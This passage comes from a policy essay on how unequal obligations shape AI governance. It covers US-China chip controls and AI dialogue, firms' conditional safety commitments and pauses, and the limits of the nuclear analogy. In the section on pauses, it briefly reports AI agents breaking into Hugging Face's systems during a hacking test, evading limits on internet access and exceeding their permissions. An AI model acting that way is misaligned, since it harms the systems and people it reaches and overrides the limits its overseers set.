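A partial test came in January 2026, when Washington relaxed one restriction. The Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, and American companies could then sell China Nvidia's H200. The chip was better than anything Chinese companies made, yet Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that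 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's decision not to buy these chips suggests that it objected to more than being denied access. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China doesn't put the race for the most powerful AI above everything else. It may also have wanted to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers, or doubted that the supply would last. The offer didn't remove the inequality, because Washington still kept Nvidia's best chips from China. But China's refusal suggests that somewhat better access would not be enough to win its cooperation on other matters, since independence from American suppliers has become a goal in itself.

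China has also tried to build cooperation that doesn't depend on Washington. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for its members.

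These proposals offer developing countries technology and a voice, much as the NPT's founders promised them reactors. They also serve Chinese interests, since countries that build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese services. But the offer is limited, because the draft rules of October 2026, described earlier, would require a Chinese developer to get a licence before exporting the weights of its largest models. The commerce ministry maintains that China's laws are defensive and aimed at no particular country, and American officials say similar things about their own controls. China therefore appears to object to being the target of export controls rather than to export controls as such.

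### Talking to Washington anyway

The first official US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration took place in the United States in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says the two governments held it as part of their trade talks. At the end of Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

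The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council confirmed it as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical apart from the name. Each side promises to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither takes on a heavier duty than the other.

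Over the next ten weeks both governments kept restricting technology and complaining about each other, but they also kept meeting.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 16 October | China publishes its draft controls on exporting large AI models |
| 27 October | A US notice says civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products |
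| 16 November | The US tightens limits on chips and on computing power rented abroad |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI |
| 27 November | Date set for the next session of the dialogue |
| 1 December | China's commerce ministry accuses the US of double standards |

The Shenzhen meeting is the most useful event here because it came three days after the new chip limits. China could have cancelled or refused to discuss AI, much as it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Instead, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. A week before the meeting, a China Daily editorial had criticized Washington for promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports, but it still supported the dialogue as a way to control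 risks.

China's grievance therefore did not stop the talks, but this proves little because China has so far given up very little by taking part. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz, and nobody has published rules or a way to check compliance.

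The November session could have gone further. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported beforehand that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Taiwan's United Daily News wrote that both governments had confirmed the date of 27 November. It remains unclear whether the session took place and, if so, what it produced. Shortly before the planned date, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said that officials still had to settle the details of even the incident channel.

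An incident channel is also easy for rivals to accept because it places about the same burden on each side, and each gains from avoiding a misunderstanding even if the other is ahead. Testing whether China's grievance limits its cooperation would require seeing how it responds to a more demanding request, such as holding back a capable model that an American company was free to sell. China might refuse because the request was unfair or because complying would be expensive, and the record so far doesn't show which reason would matter.

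Trade and AI safety could more easily become linked in future because Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue. Either could offer progress on safety in return for chips or lower tariffs. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the talks collapsed along with the truce, it would be hard to separate anger about AI restrictions from the wider trade dispute.

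### The American fear of disarming alone

Officials in Washington also complain about unequal duties. Many believe that China will not regulate its AI industry, so American safety rules would amount to what Graylin and Rosenwasser call "unilateral disarmament". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who compare Chinese, American and European Union rules in mid-2026, reply that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

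| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Voluntary federal cyber review lasting 30 days, plus some state laws | Risk assessment and testing for the most capable models, with enforcement from August 2026 | Mandatory security assessment and registration for public services |
| Labels and registration | No federal registry | Transparency and documentation duties | Public registry and mandatory labels on AI-generated content |
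| Responsibility for harm | Mostly a matter for courts and states | Strict liability for products, which member states must adopt by December 2026 | Providers answer for outputs, and the regulator can fine or suspend them |

China regulates its AI industry, despite claims that it does not. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. By the end of 2025, developers had registered more than 700 large models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

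But the Chinese rules do not cover everything that worries American officials. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Assessors look mainly for banned political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A company can pass without showing that its model would not help someone plan a biological attack. The rules also did not stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, so the October draft would be a significant change.

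This matters because the American complaint is, at least on its face, an assurance problem, and only evidence that China limits dangerous capabilities could ease it. Chinese rules on labels and political content provide almost no such evidence, and American officials cannot inspect the Cyberspace Administration's files anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the case when they write that the reciprocity American labs were waiting for "had already been there", because the burdens China had accepted were mostly different ones.

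Fear of acting alone also does not fully explain American conduct. California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in 2027, and neither state waited for China. The objection to acting alone has helped keep binding rules out of federal law, but some of the regulation has moved to the states instead.

In June, the federal government restricted an American company, even though this did some harm to American customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the government also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It was thus willing to restrict its own industry to keep a capability from foreigners. Concern about relative gains would explain this, since such restrictions might at least hold rivals back.

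Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen is harder to explain as a complaint about unequal duties. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. A global rule could bind China as well, which should appeal to someone who fears that only the United States would be restricted. Rejecting such rules in general suggests that he objects to the restriction itself or to other countries having a say in it. He might still doubt that China would obey, and nobody had proposed a specific equal rule to him. But on this evidence, convincing his administration that China accepts the same duties would not be enough to win its support.

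Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. A government that sees its lead as protection has a reason to refuse equal limits too, because they could shrink that lead.

### Countries outside both camps

Most governments own neither the leading models nor the best chips, so they have to decide whose restrictions to accept. The Netherlands is unusual because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China for years, partly at American urging. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing and opposed an American bill that would tighten those limits. He said that Dutch export controls were for the Netherlands to decide, according to the Egyptian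 outlet El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post.

During the visit he and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military uses of AI and a role for the United Nations. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls. A Beijing economist quoted in the report thought that European countries did not want to be left out of decisions about AI and were increasingly wary of Washington's unilateral decisions. This wish to be included resembles the wish for recognition that Egeland found among non-nuclear states.

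The Netherlands kept its existing controls, though, and objected to a further duty, much as Brazil has objected to wider nuclear inspections. Like Brazil, it has a commercial interest that would explain the objection without any resentment, since tighter limits would reduce ASML's sales. Berendsen's emphasis on who decides suggests that more than money was involved. One test would be whether the Dutch government accepted the same limits after negotiating them itself.

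Countries that buy AI rather than make it can respond more easily, by using more than one supplier. Singapore is a close American partner, but its national model builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. CSIS had expected some second-tier countries to join in a "Third Way" and develop less advanced AI technologies that would leave them less dependent on Washington. So far, Singapore and others have taken the more modest step of combining American products with Chinese ones, and for the most part they have not had to choose a side.

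The United Arab Emirates shows why it is difficult to attribute the use of Chinese models to unequal treatment. In May 2025 it left the second tier and reached its own agreement with Washington on access to American chips. Four months later, a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2-Think, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the promised chips had yet to arrive, so the Emirates may still have doubted that Washington would deliver. But even after getting better terms, the country was still using Chinese models, which were free, capable and easy to adapt.

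## How AI firms act when rivals have lighter duties

AI developers write most of their safety promises themselves, whereas countries usually negotiate the terms of a treaty with each other. A developer that worries about less careful rivals can therefore reserve the right to loosen its promises if those rivals do not keep comparable ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all made conditional commitments of this kind.

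### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it applies. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism.

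The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but the least careful developer determines that minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could then lower its own rate to 60%, which is still more protective than the rival's, provided it thought the overall risk would hardly change.

As part of its ordinary risk assessment, Google considers the safeguards on other publicly available models before it releases a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks (*Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, 2026). If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also treat its protection of model weights as adequate if that protection matches what others apply to similar models. Google does not list rivals'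 safeguards as a consideration when it decides whether to release a model that can automate AI research.

Google's reason is mainly about effectiveness. It says some precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A company could believe this without minding a heavier burden than its rivals. The reasoning becomes risky if every developer adopts it. Each of five developers could correctly find that its own release added little to the danger from the other four, even though the five together had created that danger.

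Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, 2025). It had promised to pause development if it could not meet the required standard (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this promise with narrower ones.

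Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone because of a "collective action problem". The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

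Anthropic had already said in the earlier policy that it might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The revision changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing.

| What Anthropic knows | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
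| All such rivals have contained the risk | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it at least matches them |
| Rivals are close, and their safeguards are unclear | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |
| A rival is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

The newer promises cover "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. They take effect only if there is strong evidence that their conditions are met. The second promise requires evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would need to know a good deal about each competitor to show this, so a single secretive developer could prevent the promise from taking effect. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other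 situations, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

Anthropic's decision to loosen its promise is some of the clearest evidence that perceived asymmetry weakens a safety commitment, because the company cites the asymmetry directly and had already raised the concern in its earlier policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It expected careless rivals to make the promise unworkable, and loosened it before any had done so.

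A company whose models are approaching a limit also has commercial reasons to remove it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Only some cited competitors' conduct.

### Signing the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offered every large developer the same terms. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary. The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a recognized way to show that they comply.

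OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta declined to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories that August.

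Meta and xAI objected mainly to what the code would require of them, not to their competitors having lighter duties. xAI accepted the chapter closest to securing dangerous capabilities and rejected the parts on transparency and copyright, so its refusal is weak evidence about whether companies resist security duties. Some of the code may have been harder for Meta to follow because it was then the leading American developer of open-weight models, but Kaplan did not emphasize that reason.

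The order of the announcements provides a small test of whether a rival's refusal deters other firms from signing. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Anthropic said three days later that it would, and Google followed on 30 July, although it worried that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Meta's refusal did not stop either company, but they gave up little by signing, since the Act still applied to Meta.

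OpenAI now keeps its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers models that fall under the AI Act. Its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law. OpenAI can revise its voluntary requirements when a rival behaves badly, but it must still comply with the Act. This is one reason a developer that fears being undercut might prefer legal requirements to voluntary commitments.

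### Size thresholds in state laws

American state laws often deliberately give large developers heavier duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything could have a model as capable as a large company's and still have lighter safety duties. The large company can then object that it is paying for safety measures its rival avoids. It can also object on security grounds alone, because criminals could use the laboratory's model.

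Newsom made a similar security argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has size thresholds but requires much less of developers. Thresholds alone were therefore not enough to make him reject a bill, though he might have tolerated them less in a more demanding one.

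Anthropic supported SB 53 even though it was likely to face the bill's heavier duties. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to disclose less about safety. In its own policy, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. The company seems willing to accept a heavier duty than a small firm as long as its closest competitors have the same one. Argentina and Brazil likewise cared most about each other's nuclear duties. But established companies can afford compliance more easily and may gain if regulation discourages newcomers.

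### Chinese developers' promises

American executives often cite Chinese developers as the rivals with lighter duties. In May 2024, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous behaviour and being open about safety.

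These promises are harder to check than the American ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organization METR, lists twelve developers that had published detailed safety policies. The list, which predates Anthropic's 2026 revision, includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. If a company signs but publishes no policy, rivals learn little about when it would hold back a model.

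The Chinese companies signed despite American chip controls, so unequal access to technology did not make them reject every safety promise. But general promises require little of companies, and Chinese companies also have to consider their own government. As described earlier, Tencent and Alibaba restricted their latest models around the time that their government was proposing export controls. They may have been preparing for Chinese regulation, whatever their American competitors were doing.

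If Anthropic and OpenAI mainly need assurance about rivals, published Chinese policies and outside testing would help more than another joint declaration, though neither would ease a fear of losing their lead.

### Pausing before rivals do

Between August and November 2026, several companies held back work even though no rival had to do the same.

| When | Company | What it held back | Immediate background |
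|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Hugging Face breach and results of cyber tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had evaded limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permissions in internal tests |
| By September | Meta | Its Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
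| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident |

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the August pause to both events.

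Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for training or to serve customers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says that the September pause also put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it does not know whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

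OpenAI had therefore paused even though it believed its rivals might not. This is evidence against the strongest version of the asymmetry argument, in which a company never slows down unless its rivals do. But pausing also protected OpenAI. Its systems had already harmed another company, and a second serious breach could have brought lawsuits, regulation and a loss of customers, so carrying on may have been more costly commercially than pausing.

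OpenAI used the cost of the September pause to argue for common standards. The company wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model before they build a more powerful one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared measure would make it easier to tell when two companies had reached the same threshold and had the same duty, though they would still have to let someone check the results.

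On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model from November until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

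This delay tests Anthropic's written commitments better than the OpenAI pauses do. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay. His description of the competition suggests that Anthropic was not far enough ahead for its promise about a significant lead to apply. OpenAI was also saying publicly that it did not know how careful other companies were. So Anthropic seems to have done more than its conditional commitments required. Those commitments may understate what a company will do when its leaders are worried, just as an unconditional pledge may overstate it.

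But every pause with an announced length was short, and each company could resume when it chose. A company might pause for six weeks without matching duties on its rivals, yet refuse to pause for a year. OpenAI's complaint about cost and Amodei's remarks about how close the competition is both suggest that unequal duties matter more the longer a pause lasts. So far, no company has held back long enough to show the longest pause it would accept without matching duties on its rivals.

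### Matching a rival's promise

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. He also committed Anthropic to letting evaluators from outside organizations work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

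In an interview published on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman had already suggested that a joint safety plan might be coming. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he wanted the industry to put competition and egos aside. His quick agreement could have come from a shared plan, public pressure after the summer's incidents or a wish not to look less responsible than Anthropic. Still, it shows that an unequal promise can lead a rival to match it rather than cause the first company to withdraw.

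Amodei thinks this happens regularly and calls it a "race to the top". Hiring is one way it works. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices influenced their choice, and says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that some candidates may name a practice just to seem a good cultural fit. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence at the same time, which pushes others to race too.

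In its February policy revision, Anthropic expected the least careful developers to set the pace, whereas in its account of a "race to the top", a careful developer leads its rivals to become more careful. Both could be right if companies copy cheap, visible practices but not expensive ones. OpenAI's pledge to match is weak evidence that rivals would also copy a long pause, because giving a few evaluators access to staff and records costs far less than going a year without a new model. The pledge is also only a promise until the evaluators start work.

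In September, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had implied that the general slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. This doesn't fit an assurance problem well, because Meta had acted alone and doubted the need for a common limit. Zuckerberg may have preferred to keep control over when Meta slowed down.

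On 29 September, Meta nevertheless joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Meta accepted the American accord after rejecting the European code. Both offered the same terms to all the large companies, so unequal duties cannot easily explain Meta's different responses. The accord was less detailed and carried less legal risk, which fits Meta's objections to the code. The companies also had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the president. The accord gives each signatory little assurance that the others will comply, because it has no legal way to hold them to it.

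### Sharing information about attacks

Companies can cooperate on security without agreeing to slow down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

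A duty to share warnings is easier to accept than a pause, because each member also receives them. If one company discovers a way around its safeguards that also works on other models, every member can fix the weakness before criminals use it. The company that reports it loses little if it does not have to reveal how it trains its models. The benefits may still be unequal, since a company with a large security team will probably find more weaknesses than it learns about from others.

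The agreement left out xAI and every Chinese developer. These outsiders may therefore fix known weaknesses later than members do, and attackers can move to their models. Excluding them may make sense when a report describes how to carry out an attack or when members do not trust an outsider to keep it secret. But a warning that did not reveal the method could help outsiders protect their users at little risk to members.

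Members have also worked together against distillation. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies that were copying their models by this method. In this case the excluded developers are the suspected threat, and being left out harms them beyond the loss of warnings.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. That estimate covers more than distillation, since a follower can also copy efficient methods, learn from published research or benefit from theft. Even so, American companies have a commercial reason to stop distillation as well as a security one. The three competitors may find it easy to cooperate on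 this because the main burden falls on others.

Companies find it harder to agree among themselves to develop models more slowly, because under competition law an agreement between rivals to limit output can look like a cartel. The large AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a "ruse" and propose another way to organize safety talks. Their suspicion matters here because a company that asks for equal limits may want protection from competition. Warnings about specific attacks do not raise the same problem, and governments could permit them without letting rivals agree on when to release products.

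### Competition, incidents and expected regulation

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research when necessary. The statement treats unequal restraint as a competitive problem and does not call it unfair.

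ChinaTalk questions how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down. If they waited longer before releasing models, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. For example, if this learning is worth six months of progress to China, an extra six-month delay in American releases would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of fresh models, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would reduce the lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it.

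If that estimate is right, executives who fear being overtaken by China are partly mistaken about the effect of unequal duties, though the fear could still influence them. The estimate is less reassuring to an American company worried about an American rival, because OpenAI loses none of its lead if Anthropic delays training by six weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its unilateral delay, according to WPXI, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Other news could have caused part of the rise, and one day's trading can't show how the delay will affect sales. But the rise suggests restraint can have commercial benefits, perhaps because investors expect a careful company to avoid expensive accidents or to do well under future rules.

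Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than rivals' duties do. The company paused soon after finding that its systems had behaved dangerously, and there is no sign that competitors had accepted new limits just beforehand. Anthropic's November delay did not follow such an incident, but it came weeks after METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. Amodei may therefore have become more worried about the danger without changing his view of the competition.

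Both companies were also preparing for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company that already follows such rules would spend less than its rivals to comply with them, and could cite its own conduct when lobbying for them. It therefore has a reason to accept heavier duties for a while, because a law could later impose them on everyone.

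Anthropic's handling of its delay could help separate these explanations. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. If it was, and Anthropic started training anyway after a rival had moved ahead, competition would be the likely reason. If Anthropic kept waiting despite a rival's release, its concern about safety would have outweighed the unequal burden, at least for a few more weeks.

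## Which nuclear findings apply to AI

In the nuclear cases, complaints about unequal duties had less effect on whether countries joined or stayed in agreements than on how they responded to further demands. AI might not follow the same pattern, because the two technologies differ in how heavily an unequal duty burdens a country, what the country can do instead of accepting it, and how easily others can check that it complies.

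### A dangerous thing that people can copy

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce and can be measured by inspectors. A model's weights are a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. By their count, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They concede that nobody could stop people from using the models whose weights are already public.

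Because model weights can be copied, exclusion is less complete and an excluded country has less to resent. But copying also makes each refusal to join an agreement more damaging. India armed only itself when it stayed out of the NPT, whereas a developer that publishes a dangerous model gives the capability to everyone with enough computing power. An agreement on model weights could therefore fail even with membership of about 97%, the level that counts as a success for the NPT.

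Copying also limits what a leader can offer in return. In Stafford and Trager's model, continued sharing can work where a single transfer fails. Handing over weights is a single transfer, because the leader can't take them back. API access is more like reactor fuel, which a supplier delivers year after year and can cut off. Recipients dislike that dependence, and the American order of June 2026 gave them good reason to.

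Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that so few suppliers will keep control of the technology. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and think Chinese companies could eventually learn to make equivalents. If they are right, chip suppliers will gradually lose their leverage, whereas nuclear suppliers still had enough to influence Argentina in the 1990s.

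### Companies as well as governments

Governments made the decisions in the nuclear cases, but private companies build the leading AI models. Governments would therefore have to agree on a treaty with each other and then impose its duties on their own companies, which could lobby against those duties. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the top laboratories as able to change global security faster than states can design rules.

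This adds parties who can object to unequal obligations, but it also adds a remedy. A national law can bind every domestic competitor at once, and courts can enforce it, so a government can largely solve the assurance problem between two of its own companies. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way. The nuclear findings are therefore more useful for predicting how those two governments will treat each other than how OpenAI will treat Anthropic.

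### A better alternative to joining

Most of the countries that joined the NPT were not close to being able to build a bomb, but China's AI developers are only months behind American ones. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

In the earlier example, country B got 3 by joining the agreement, country A got 8, and each got 1 without it. Suppose each would now get 2.5 without it. B still joins if it cares only about its own payoff. If B also dislikes getting less than A, it refuses when each unit of the gap lowers the value of joining by more than 0.1, compared with 0.4 before. If B doesn't mind the gap but doubts that A will comply, it needs 90% confidence that A will, up from 60%.

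Any objection to an agreement, whether resentment, distrust or cost, is more likely to keep a country out if it has a good alternative to joining. China has a better alternative to an AI agreement than a typical country had to the NPT, so unequal duties are more likely to keep it out. If it did stay out, it would be no easier than with the NPT to tell which objection was responsible.

Most other countries cannot build a leading model, and their main alternative to accepting American terms is to download a Chinese one. That alternative would become weaker if China joined an agreement and its developers stopped publishing weights, so China's decision would affect how much these countries could demand.

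### What exclusion costs

Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, while AI has uses in almost every industry. A country that gives up uranium enrichment can still buy fuel for its reactors, but a country without advanced AI could fall behind in medicine, software and manufacturing. Because exclusion from AI would do more harm, more governments will probably refuse unequal obligations, even those that care little about fairness. For the same reason, access to AI is more valuable compensation than the reactors that the NPT offered.

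Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Negotiators could therefore offer many intermediate levels of access, such as an older model or a supervised supply of chips, instead of dividing countries into two classes. However, governments may never feel they have enough AI capability. France could deter an attack without matching the American arsenal, but a country with the second-best AI may worry about each further month it falls behind. This makes disputes over relative gains harder to settle than they were under the NPT.

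### Compliance that is harder to check

Inspectors could find the largest AI facilities easily. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can run an old model or train a new one. One method would be to connect the chips with slow cables. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow the permitted use.

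The limits would also have to tighten over time. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink much from year to year, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At that rate, two chips could do the work of 16 within about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although a few researchers with ordinary computers might do some of it unnoticed.

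Kaplow's finding that effective verification attracted states to the NPT applies to AI only if inspections can reassure states that others are complying. AI may be more like biological weapons in this respect. The United States rejected biological weapons inspections it thought would expose its secrets without catching violators.

### The debate on the nuclear analogy

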